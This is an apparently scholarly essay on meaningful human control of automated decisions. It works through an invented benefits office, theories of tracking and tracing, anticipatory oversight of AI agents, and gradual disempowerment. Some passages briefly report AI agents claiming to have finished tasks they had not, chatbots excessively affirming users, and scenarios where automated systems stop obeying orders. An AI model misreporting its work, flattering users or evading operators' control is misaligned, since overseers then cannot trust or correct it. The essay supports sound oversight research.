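In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee said a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view within the time available. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, but Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement".

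Together, these tests yield five conditions. A reviewer needs information about both the case and the system, time to use that information, the competence to judge it, the authority to depart from the system's output, and enough independence to form her own view. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another, so even an expert with full authority cannot read the file in 54 seconds.

| Condition | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
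|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The whole file | The file and a score, perhaps without its basis | A recommendation, and a file too long to read | The whole file for 50 claims; no reviewer for 950 |
| Time | 9 minutes | 9 minutes | 54 seconds | 9 minutes for 50 claims; none for 950 |
| Competence | Daily practice on all kinds of claims | The same | Practice mostly in confirming recommendations | Practice on exceptions only |
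| Authority | Full | Full, if managers accept departures from the score | Full on paper | Over 50 claims |
| Independence | No output to copy | Depends on when the officer sees the score | Weak, because the recommendation comes first | Possible for 50 claims, which the program selected |

Stage 2 could meet all five conditions at little cost. The office would have to explain the score to its officers and could have them record a provisional view of each claim before the program shows them the score.

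Stage 3 is much harder to repair, because the shortage of time also undermines the officer's authority. If she gives the full 9 minutes to 25 of her 500 claims, she uses half her day and has about 28 seconds for each of the other 475. Giving 9 minutes to 50 claims leaves no time for the remaining 450. She may reject any recommendation, but every serious investigation takes time away from other claimants.

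### Blame without power

An officer in this position may still take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this role to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In an automated system, the person closest to the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

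One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and acted accordingly. They received much of the blame, although they had relied on the instruments the designers gave them.

If the program in the benefits office gets 1% of claims wrong and the officers at stage 3 catch none of the errors, each officer signs five wrong decisions a day. An inquiry will find the officers' names long before it finds out who decided on 54 seconds per claim. The argument from accountability then counts against having a named officer, because her signature makes it easier for everyone else to avoid answering for the result.

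Defenders reply that they did not ask for an officer like the one at stage 3. They think blame should depend on the five conditions, so if the office denied its reviewers time, whoever set the staffing should answer for the errors. The Uber ruling is consistent with this view, since the company gained no legal protection from reviewers whose role was symbolic. But I expect few organisations to volunteer that their reviewers have only a symbolic role, so the reply depends on outsiders being able to check. Such checks matter more because human review can exempt a system from stricter rules, which gives its operator a motive to overstate how thorough the review is.

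### Regulating the whole system

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise the habit of answering every worry about an algorithm by adding a person. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine together can fail in ways that neither would alone, even though such lists make it easy to infer that the combination will have the strengths of both. For example, an officer may assume that the program has checked a claimant's identity, while the program's designers assumed that the officer would do it.

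Policymakers also often fail to specify what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles: correcting errors, acting as a backup when the system fails, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, bearing responsibility, standing in for human values, slowing the process down, preserving human jobs, and helping people deal with the system. These roles have different requirements. An officer who is meant to correct errors needs the file and time to read it. One who is meant to slow the process down is failing if she clears 500 claims a day. An officer whose only role is to bear responsibility can fill it without any control over the decision, which is how moral crumple zones come about.

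Crootof and colleagues propose instead to regulate the whole human-machine system, as governments already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. In the benefits office, this could mean limiting the number of claims per officer, testing how the screen presents a recommendation, and forbidding managers to penalise officers who often disagree with the program. The researchers take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide, and say this is partly because they generally cannot agree among themselves.

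Much of this is compatible with keeping a person at each decision, since the five conditions are demands on the surrounding system. The disagreement is over whether a well-regulated system may leave the person out. A railway regulator would accept an automatic brake that needs no driver's approval if it prevented more collisions. Someone who believes that a benefits claimant is owed another person's consideration would not accept a program that decides claims on its own, however accurate it was.

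If the office acted on that belief by having officers spend 9 minutes on every claim again, the program would save them no time. Having officers decide only the claims where the outcome could hurt the claimant would take less time. If the program proposed to refuse 200 claims a day, four officers could give each of those claimants 9 minutes. The office would also have to decide what counts as a refusal, because a claimant who receives too little money has a grievance too. Ben Green concluded from a 2022 review of 41 oversight policies that people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them. If he was right, even four attentive officers may not provide the oversight the office expects.

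### The people around the loop

More recently, Banks (2026) has treated the lone reviewer as part of the problem. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, she argues that the quality of oversight depends on the relationships professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. She draws on research in fields such as radiology, policing and law, which found that professionals' expertise arises through their dealings with others and is not simply an individual trait.

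AI can weaken these relationships even when every reviewer has enough time. A precise-looking risk score gives an officer less reason to consult a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. An officer who gets used to such agreement may become less willing to hear a colleague's criticism. Developers also need contact with officers, who know which data are unreliable and can help monitor the program.

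Human control also involves the person the decision is about. Crick similarly treats notice, reasons, challenge and redress as part of the same system as technical monitoring. A claimant who explains her March payslip corrects the officer's understanding of her case, and if the officer can pass the explanation on to a programmer, it may also help the next claimant.

Banks's argument is theoretical, and its application to routine benefit claims is still a hypothesis. If it is right, giving the two officers at stage 3 their 9 minutes back would only partly fix the problem. Each would still have just one colleague to consult, compared with 19 for an officer at stage 1, and might have no way to reach the programmers or the claimant. An inspector could check this fairly easily by asking the officers when they last discussed a doubtful claim with anyone, and whether the decision changed.

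## The case for designing systems that answer to human reasons

More time, more colleagues and a way to contact the programmers would help officers judge the claims they see. But at stage 4, the program closes 950 claims a day that no officer sees. A group of philosophers and engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, argue that people can control even those decisions. They say this control depends on whether the system responds to the right human reasons, and on whether somebody understands it and accepts responsibility for what it does. Their definition of the system includes the staff, their training and the office's rules as well as the software.

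Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduced the account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wanted to turn a principle from the weapons debate into requirements that engineers could design for.

### Why presence is not enough

They argue that a person can be in the loop and able to affect part of a process, but unable to affect the part that matters most morally, such as the rule that sorts claims at stage 4. Even someone whose actions make a real difference may misjudge what the system can do, or be unable to respond properly under her working conditions.

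A government cannot fix this by declaring somebody responsible. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and convicting a person who lacked them would be unfair and difficult.

People can control an outcome without being present when it happens. A legislator who raises a housing allowance controls what thousands of claimants receive without meeting any of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view that someone must always decide shortly before each outcome. They also doubt that existing military procedures are enough to preserve control at a distance, so their account does not automatically excuse what armies or agencies already do.

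### Guidance control

This account of control at a distance draws on the debate over free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has causes, because responsibility depends on how a person came to act, not on a special power to escape causation. This makes compatibilist theories easier to extend to machines. If responsibility required a uniquely human power at the moment of choice, handing any decision to a machine would end responsibility for that decision.

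The compatibilist theory they use comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. Guidance control has two conditions.

The process that leads to a person's action must be responsive to reasons. This means that, in a broad enough range of circumstances, the process would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in the street in need of help may agree that he ought to go out, but his phobia keeps him indoors. The process behind his decision does not respond to a reason he accepts.

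The process must also be her own. She has to see, on the basis of evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly react to her because of them. Someone who has been brainwashed does not meet this condition, because she is responding to another person's reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does, because she chose to rely on chance and cannot blame the coin for the result.

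The coin is already a simple decision-making device outside the person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further and treat an automated system as part of the process through which people decide and act. They turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking, and ownership into one called tracing.

### Tracking

The philosopher Robert Nozick used the idea of tracking to explain knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Federer serving for the championship against Nadal, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won this year's Wimbledon. In fact, rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final between the same players, which Federer won. Play later resumes and Federer wins again. The viewer's belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have held it even if he had lost this year, so it does not track the result.

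A system tracks a reason in much the same sense. Let R be a reason and D the decision that R supports, and hold the rest of the case fixed. The system tracks R if two things are true across a wide range of situations:

- If R held, the system would reach D.
- If R did not hold, the system would not reach D.

For the benefits program, R might be the fact that a claimant's overtime was a single payment, and D the decision to leave it out of her regular income.

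A system can be very accurate without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud score could likewise do well on last year's claims by relying on the postcode of one criminal gang. Its success rate would not reveal this, but an auditor could test for it by submitting pairs of invented claims that differ in a single fact and checking that the decision changes when it should, and only then.

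The system must respond to people's reasons as well as to the facts of a case. If parliament decided that single payments should count as income after all, the program would have to start counting them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require this "no matter how many system levels, models, software, or devices" separate a person from the outcome. They do not demand perfection, so people must decide how reliable a system has to be for a given use.

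The reasons a system answers to can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than its operator, and sometimes they should be. If an officer believes that girls need less money, a student-grant program that ignores his belief would track the law better than he does. Designers can also change a system's surroundings instead of its software. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have its own lane, and the benefits office could send every claimant with an irregular income straight to an officer.

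A person can have control in this sense and still do wrong. If a commander seeks a military advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the attack as under her control and hold her guilty for it. By the same logic, a manager who knows that the program misreads late wages, but runs it anyway to clear the backlog, controls the wrongful refusals. Meaningful human control is therefore not enough to ensure that claimants are treated fairly.

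### Reasons near to and far from an action

Most actions have several reasons behind them. When a self-driving car steers right, the driver may want to leave the motorway, but she also wants to get home, and perhaps to be rested for work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to the action in time and narrow in content, from distal ones, such as plans, values and the norms of a role. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the distinction matters because a car can brake, merge and give way correctly and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely and not just quickly.

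In the benefits office, a manager's instruction to close claims within two days is a proximal reason. The distal reason is the purpose of the benefit, such as helping people who lose their income pay the rent. A program may follow the instruction perfectly and still fail to serve that purpose. Its managers could easily miss the failure because they would be measuring how quickly claims are closed.

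### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to control the car at that moment. She is still responsible, because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Philosophers say her responsibility traces back to that earlier choice.

Automated systems involve many people, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for responsibility among all of them. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let her do what she ought to do. But she cannot inspect everything herself, and if the fault lies in the design, responsibility may trace back to the engineers. The engineers also have a duty to build the system so that she can make her checks.

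Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand its capabilities and its possible effects on the world. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the whole condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, and they would close it partly through training. They want to prevent harm as much as to assign blame, since a person who knows a system's limits and knows that she will answer for it has both the means and the motive to stop a bad outcome.

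### Both conditions in the benefits office

Suppose the program at stage 4 passes every test with paired claims. The firm that wrote it has closed, and successive contractors have patched it without keeping notes. The director knows that the public will hold her responsible, but she doesn't know how the program treats unusual incomes and can't find out. An IT specialist could probably work out its rules, but he considers its decisions the director's business. The program meets the tracking condition, at least for the facts the auditor tested, but fails the tracing condition.

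This might do no harm for years. But when the law changed or a new kind of job produced a new kind of payslip, nobody would be both able and motivated to notice that the program needed changing. The Dutch agencies whose decision rules even IT experts could no longer trace were in a similar position.

Leaving the letter unchanged makes matters worse. Suppose nobody has told the officer named on it that the program now closes claims on her behalf. A claimant or a court that contacts her will find someone who cannot explain the decision and did not know that anyone would hold her to account for it, so she meets neither half of the tracing condition. Somebody else could meet both, such as a director who understood the program and accepted responsibility for it, but people who relied on the letter would still go to the officer.

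*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a milder case. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects an applicant on the recommendation of an accredited hiring program. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert cannot see its reasoning and has good grounds to trust it. On one view that Kozlovski considers, Herbert is not to blame because he lacked the knowledge that blame requires, though he at least knew that he was using a program.

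Neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to tell the claimant that a program handled her claim, because both conditions concern the people who design and run the system. A program could follow the law closely, and a director could understand it and accept responsibility, while the claimant still believed that an officer had read her file. Supporters of this account who also want disclosure need a separate argument for it, for example that the claimant must know which mistake to contest.

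### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing are rather abstract for someone building a program. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes four properties that are more practical. The table applies each one to stage 4.

| Property | What it would mean at stage 4 |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral operating domain and stays inside it | The office states which claims the program may close, and the program passes on all others |
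| People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | Officers and program mean the same thing by "regular income", and officers know which documents it cannot read |
| People have the ability and authority to match their responsibility | Whoever answers for the 950 claims can reopen them or suspend the program, and has time to do so |
| Explicit links connect the software's actions to people who know they are responsible | A log leads from each closed claim to the person who approved the rule, who knew at the time that she would answer for it |

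The first property adapts a term from the car industry, where an "operational design domain" is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which an automated car can function. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which a system ought to function. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but it should not be.

The third property comes with an ordering, which they take from earlier work on human-machine systems:

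ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should not have authority over tasks they cannot perform, or responsibility for tasks they have no authority over. By this rule, the officer at stage 3 is responsible for more than she is able to do, and so is a manager who approves a hiring program's recommendations without assessing the candidates.

The fourth property requires links in both directions. People who make morally significant decisions about the system should know that they are responsible for them, and anyone who later examines an outcome should be able to identify the decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. The property would rule out the misleading signature even in an office whose director accepted responsibility, because the person examining the refusal could not readily identify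 the director.

They consider a system that completely lacks any of these four properties to be outside meaningful human control, but having all four to some degree does not guarantee such control. How much of each is enough depends on the context, and they don't specify it. This is a weakness if an office wants to use the list as a certificate, since almost any office could claim a little of each property. The list is more useful for showing which properties a system lacks.

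### Measuring control in a driving simulator

Researchers from several disciplines developed the four properties through discussion, so they rest on argument rather than experiment. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) was an early attempt to measure some of them. In the study, 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36 and mostly from the university community in Delft, used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. They repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a rural road while the car held its speed at 50 km/h and an automated system helped to steer.

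Each driver completed one manual run and eight automated ones, four in each of two modes. Under shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time, with or against each other's force. Under traded control, a push on the wheel gave the driver full authority, and the automation took over again after the driver had relaxed their grip for more than a second. In every automated run, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist and would crash unless the driver intervened. After each run, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they had felt in control, felt responsible, understood the car and felt understood by it.

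Drivers reacted to the failure sooner under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, although the researchers had to detect reactions differently in the two modes. They also left more time before a possible collision and used less force at the wheel. These results fit the idea that people who take part continuously stay more alert than people who wait to intervene.

The ratings were harder to explain. The data confirmed only one of the 15 relationships that George and colleagues had predicted between what drivers did and how they felt. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her, even though the car was following a pre-recorded path and could not understand anyone. Contrary to another prediction, later reactions to the failure were associated with a stronger feeling of control. Drivers also reported feeling highly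 responsible in both modes, possibly because the researchers had told them in advance to intervene when the system behaved unsafely.

The study had so few drivers that it could easily have missed an effect, and George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method. They also state that feeling in control does not show that a person has control, so a benefits office that surveyed its officers and found them confident would learn little about whether they could stop a wrong decision. The study also did not test whether the car served anyone's distal reasons, or examine people other than the driver.

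### What the phrase can mean

The account has also drawn criticism from philosophers, including some who want to improve it. Kozlovski lists Robbins among the writers who still find the phrase "meaningful human control" vague and contested. Each word can be read in several ways. "Meaningful" could describe the control, the person (a program that reads X-rays needs a radiologist), or the things in life that people should decide for themselves, such as what makes a good employee. "Human" could mean the designer, the operator, the government or the person whose case is being decided. It could also describe a style of deciding, in which case a machine that weighed moral reasons as people do would count even if nobody was involved in the decision. "Control" could cover the training data, the outputs or the choice to use the system at all.

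A benefits office could exploit this by reporting that its program was under human control because a minister had approved it, even though no officer could correct a refusal and no claimant had any say.

The tracing requirement answers part of the objection because it requires somebody to understand the program and answer for it, so a program that merely reasons like a person does not meet it. The best answer to the rest is to be specific. An outsider can check the claim that "the director can suspend the program, and any officer can reopen a closed claim", but not the claim that "the program is under meaningful human control".

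### Which reasons, and whose

Veluwenkamp raised a more technical problem, which Baum and colleagues take up. A motivating reason is what a person takes herself to be acting on. A normative reason is one that actually counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. Suppose a manager wrongly believes that people who move house often are likely to cheat. A program that penalises frequent movers then tracks her motivating reason, but no normative reason supports the penalty.

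Veluwenkamp argues that control requires tracking normative reasons. This fits the theory's origins, since the agoraphobic man has motives but lacks guidance control because he cannot act on a good reason. But on some moral theories, a reason to relieve a family's hunger is a reason for everyone. If the program responds to that reason, its response does not show whose reason it is tracking, so tracking cannot identify who is responsible.

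Baum and colleagues reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. For example, a supervisor has a reason to make time for her own students that a stranger lacks. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role. A simpler solution is to assign responsibility through tracing alone, without tracking, because tracing already requires an identifiable person. This seems to sacrifice little, and the theory no longer depends on a disputed view about reasons.

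It is also harder to test whether a system tracks normative reasons, because people disagree about them. A minister and a claimant's lawyer could agree on everything the program does and still disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. Their theory shows where a moral argument is needed but does not settle it.

Kozlovski's own criticism is that reasons sometimes fail to settle a choice. On his reading, a system that tracks reasons must identify the relevant ones, weigh them and act on the result. Suppose the benefits office has one hardship payment left. One claimant faces eviction and another cannot pay for her disabled son's care. After careful thought, an officer might conclude that neither claim is stronger, but that they are not exactly equal either, since if they were, another €10 of rent arrears would decide the matter. A program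 will still rank one claimant above the other, perhaps because their scores differ in the third decimal place.

Kozlovski argues that such cases threaten tracing as well as tracking. In this example, the director could explain why the family that received the money deserved it, but not why it came before the other family, and no person had decided that question. The office could have the program pass close cases to an officer, if it can recognise them. Or the director could choose and publish a tie-breaking rule in advance, such as a lottery. Either way, a person would have made the choice that the reasons left open. This repairs the account without overturning it, but it means that a program that always gives a confident answer is less suited to human control than one that can report a tie.

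### Overseeing agents before and after they act

The two conditions are harder to meet when an AI agent takes many small steps instead of making one decision per case. Baum and colleagues (September 2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts her messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every step, she might as well do the work herself, but if she reviews only monthly totals, she will miss things that matter to her. For example, the agent might have a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a taken slot, while most of the refusals over a week fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this pattern but could not see it from any single refusal.

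Baum and colleagues' solution draws on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which describes what people still do when a machine performs a task. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up because attention drifts, and more automation makes it harder. Their solution therefore moves most of the effort to before and after the agent acts, an approach they call anticipatory oversight.

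Before the agent starts, its user writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

- **purposes**, such as keeping correspondence up to date;
- **limits on authority**, such as never forwarding unpublished work;
- **considerations** to weigh when no rule settles a case, such as her commitment to her students;
- **triggers** for handing a matter back to her, such as an unfamiliar request with high stakes.

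The agent then acts within the agenda. Afterwards she inspects what it did, looking for patterns as well as individual mistakes, and revises the agenda for the next round. She might learn from the first week's refusals that she cares more about student meetings than the agenda indicated. Each cycle of specification, action and inspection makes more of her distal reasons explicit. She still intervenes during the work, when the triggers require the agent to stop and ask.

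This works only if she can state reasons and exceptions in the agenda, she can read the agent's records, and her revisions reach the agent quickly. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that current agents may fall short. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when they had not, a failure that an inspection relying on the agents' own reports would miss. They conclude that people should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot meet the requirements.

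### Answering without being at fault

Anticipatory oversight comes with a theory of responsibility that builds on Kiener's earlier work. A person is answerable for a harm if the people it affects may demand that she account for it. Answerability is "strict" if it does not depend on her having done anything wrong. If the agent leaks a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen, the head of the research group still owes her colleague an answer. She may be able to justify or excuse what happened, or only to apologise. Blame arises only if her answer is inadequate.

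Baum and colleagues hold her responsible even though she could not have foreseen or stopped that particular leak, because the agenda gave her an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general. The company that supplied the agent may also be responsible, but that does not reduce her responsibility.

Unlike tracking and tracing, strict answerability gives a claimant standing to demand an answer, so somebody has to make the relevant records available to her. It also gives the office a reason to tell her about the program, since she can hardly demand an account of one she has never heard of.

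### The illusion of control

Agendas, logs and inspection schedules look like control even if no one uses them. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that an agenda that gives reasons is visibly different from a list of ticked boxes, that reading the records for patterns is different from merely keeping them, and that the user remains answerable whether or not she has completed the paperwork. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion of control, and that it only makes the illusion easier to identify.

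Somebody still has to check the program's decisions for mistreatment, which takes a lot of work in a large office. An inspector who spent 9 minutes on each claim could check 50 of the 950 automatic decisions in a full day, or about 5%. If the program mistreated 1 claimant in 100, she would find a case roughly every two days and might need weeks to recognise the pattern. This is far less work than having officers decide every claim, but it is still a full-time job, and a manager under pressure could cut it without any claimant noticing.

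The proposal also fits the head of a research group better than it fits the benefits office. Baum and colleagues limit it to one person who oversees one or more agents, and say it needs further work to cover institutions or several people who share oversight. A benefits office has a minister who sets the policy, a director who runs the service and a supplier who maintains the software. Before adopting the proposal, the office would have to decide which of them writes the agenda, and give that person the power to change the program when an inspection finds a problem.

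## The case that small substitutions add up to a loss of control

Cutting an inspector's post in one benefits office is a small decision, and the office might run well for years afterwards. Some researchers worry that if thousands of organisations each make many such decisions, people would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, perhaps permanently. This hypothesis is called gradual disempowerment. It could happen without any machine seizing power, even if every program did exactly what its owner asked.

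*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and set out the argument in detail. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the argument to a wider audience in October 2026.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments and markets broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. They call this alignment, a word AI researchers usually apply to software, and argue that nothing guarantees it. People keep institutions aligned in two ways.

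Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering an institution, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, whether or not they care about her, and she can pay for it because somebody else needs the work she does. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for over a century. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

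Replacing human labour and judgement would weaken people's influence over companies. A strike has little force against an employer who can manage without the strikers, and a boycott by people with no wages would barely reduce a company's sales. A harmful industry that struggles to recruit people today could use software instead.

Kulveit and colleagues add that some institutions already reward harmful results, and that AI would pursue those results more effectively. If a company profits from videos that people regret watching, better software will probably make the videos harder to stop watching. The harm would also spread, because economic power buys political influence and political decisions shape the economy. People might eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider this a possible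 existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. Historical evidence supports the idea that institutions treat people better when they need them. The claim that AI will replace people in almost every role is a forecast. The conclusion depends heavily on this forecast, because people who still did some indispensable work would keep some bargaining power.

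### What a state needs people for

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and administer the law. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need did much to make states more inclusive and responsive. A government that depends on skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, to show what happens when a state needs its citizens less. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state that raised most of its revenue from AI companies could develop the same problems. The comparison is useful but not decisive, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway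 still needs its citizens to run its ministries and police its streets, and a heavily automated state would not.

Soldiers and police officers limit a government's power because they can refuse orders and have friends and relatives among the people they might be told to harm. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce that need and could let a government stop protests before they had any effect.

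Officials limit power in a similar way, through the discretion that Lipsky described. Suppose a minister secretly orders the benefits office to refuse claims from a district that voted against him. At stage 1 he needs 20 officers to comply, any of whom could stall, refuse or call a newspaper, whereas at stage 4 he needs only someone who can alter the program. The officers' ability to object was never part of their job description, so the office would be unlikely to consider its loss when deciding whether to replace them.

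Governments have good reasons to replace officials with software. It applies rules consistently and runs all night. Kulveit and colleagues note that, if its owners can control it, it also doesn't take bribes, build a rival power base or defy orders on principle. The old student-grant officers showed how badly people can use their discretion.

### Why organisations keep replacing people

Competition is the most obvious pressure. If AI makes faster and better decisions about investments or suppliers, a firm that has people check each one will lose business to a firm that doesn't. A public benefits office has no rivals for its claimants, so the pressure reaches it less directly, through budgets and comparisons with other governments. The Emirates, for example, plan to assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI. The pressure is strongest in defence, where a country that falls behind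 could lose its security.

Software also has economies of scale that people lack. An agency has to train each new officer, but it can copy a working program for the price of the computing power.

Regulation can give employers another reason to choose AI over people. Employers who hire people have to comply with minimum wages and safety standards, and usually pay social security contributions. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI operated in a "regulatory vacuum" with few equivalent costs. That description is now outdated, at least in the European Union, but employers who use AI still don't have to pay it a minimum wage or fund a pension for it.

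Organisations may also stop investing in people before automation arrives. If the benefits office expects a program to take over in three years, it has little reason to train new officers now, and students have little reason to learn the work. The office will then compare the program with a smaller and less practised staff than it would otherwise have had, which makes the forecast that machines will do the job better more likely to come true.

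### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people could lose influence while living comfortably, from absolute disempowerment, in which people could lose the means to live. The researchers describe both for each of the three systems they study.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People stay well off through investments or state payments, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions | People struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials |
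| Culture | Human art thrives in niches, while AI produces and selects most of what people see | People can no longer understand the culture around them, and AI systems exploit their weaknesses |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass and what existing laws mean | The state pursues its own survival under rules that people cannot understand, and shuts them out of decisions |

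Relative disempowerment would be hard to recognise because many of the usual measures would improve. The economy would grow, crime might fall, and benefit payments might arrive sooner. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have more ways than ever to produce and share their art but remain marginal in the states around them.

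Some people might reasonably accept less influence in return for a more comfortable life. Kulveit and colleagues still regard the loss as enormous, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards goals it chose. Losing influence would also leave people poorly placed to resist if their comfort were threatened.

Individuals can lose influence over their own lives too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes the structural loss of control from "situational disempowerment", in which relying on a chatbot distorts a person's beliefs, values or actions. The two could be connected. If teams that rely on AI in this way outcompete teams that don't, more of the important work will reflect values that the people on those teams would not otherwise hold.

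### Other accounts of a slow loss

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described a similar process in which civilisation ends up "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is best at pursuing goals that people can measure, so it would widen the gap between those goals and what people really want. Police forces, for example, might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People would correct the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

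Christiano described a world in which people had failed to make AI systems try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if each system followed its instructions, because the institutions giving the instructions would no longer need people. This makes their claim more surprising but also harder to defend, since the owners of obedient systems could presumably ask those systems how to avoid losing control.

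Christiano also imagined a more sudden loss of control after a long period of automation. In this scenario, military leaders still have formal authority, but they give an order and nothing happens. They then find that the systems they would use to respond also fail to carry out orders, which leaves them no way to enforce their authority.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and lost jobs reinforce one another and weaken society's ability to recover. A further shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse, so a government worried about relative disempowerment would have to treat some kinds of success as possible warning signs, whereas one worried about Kasirzadeh's scenario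 would look for fragility.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes an "erosion of control" through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", but puts more weight on dependence. In its account, AI systems start by writing emails and end up managing supply chains too complex for anyone to follow, and each increase in speed means that organisations need more AI to keep up. Eventually people lose the skills to take over, and although they could still switch the systems off, doing so would cut off their own livelihoods.

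The worry predates these papers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls it "value erosion", citing unpublished 2019 notes by Allan Dafoe, and stresses that people might voluntarily and gradually hand over influence to systems more competent than they are.

### How every step can pass review

Suppose that people make all 1,000 decisions a day at an agency, and that each year the agency delegates 15% of the decisions they still make. The agency has promised to reassess its policy if the number falls by more than 20% in any year. The figures are invented. After *n* years, the number left is:

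1,000 × 0.85ⁿ

| Year | Decisions people still make | Fall since the previous year | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – |
| 1 | 850 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | about 723 | 15% | 28% |
| 5 | about 444 | 15% | 56% |
| 10 | about 197 | 15% | 80% |

After ten years, people make about 20% of the decisions, and the agency has never had to reassess anything. It could truthfully report that automation was slowing, because it delegated 150 decisions in the first year and only about 35 in the tenth.

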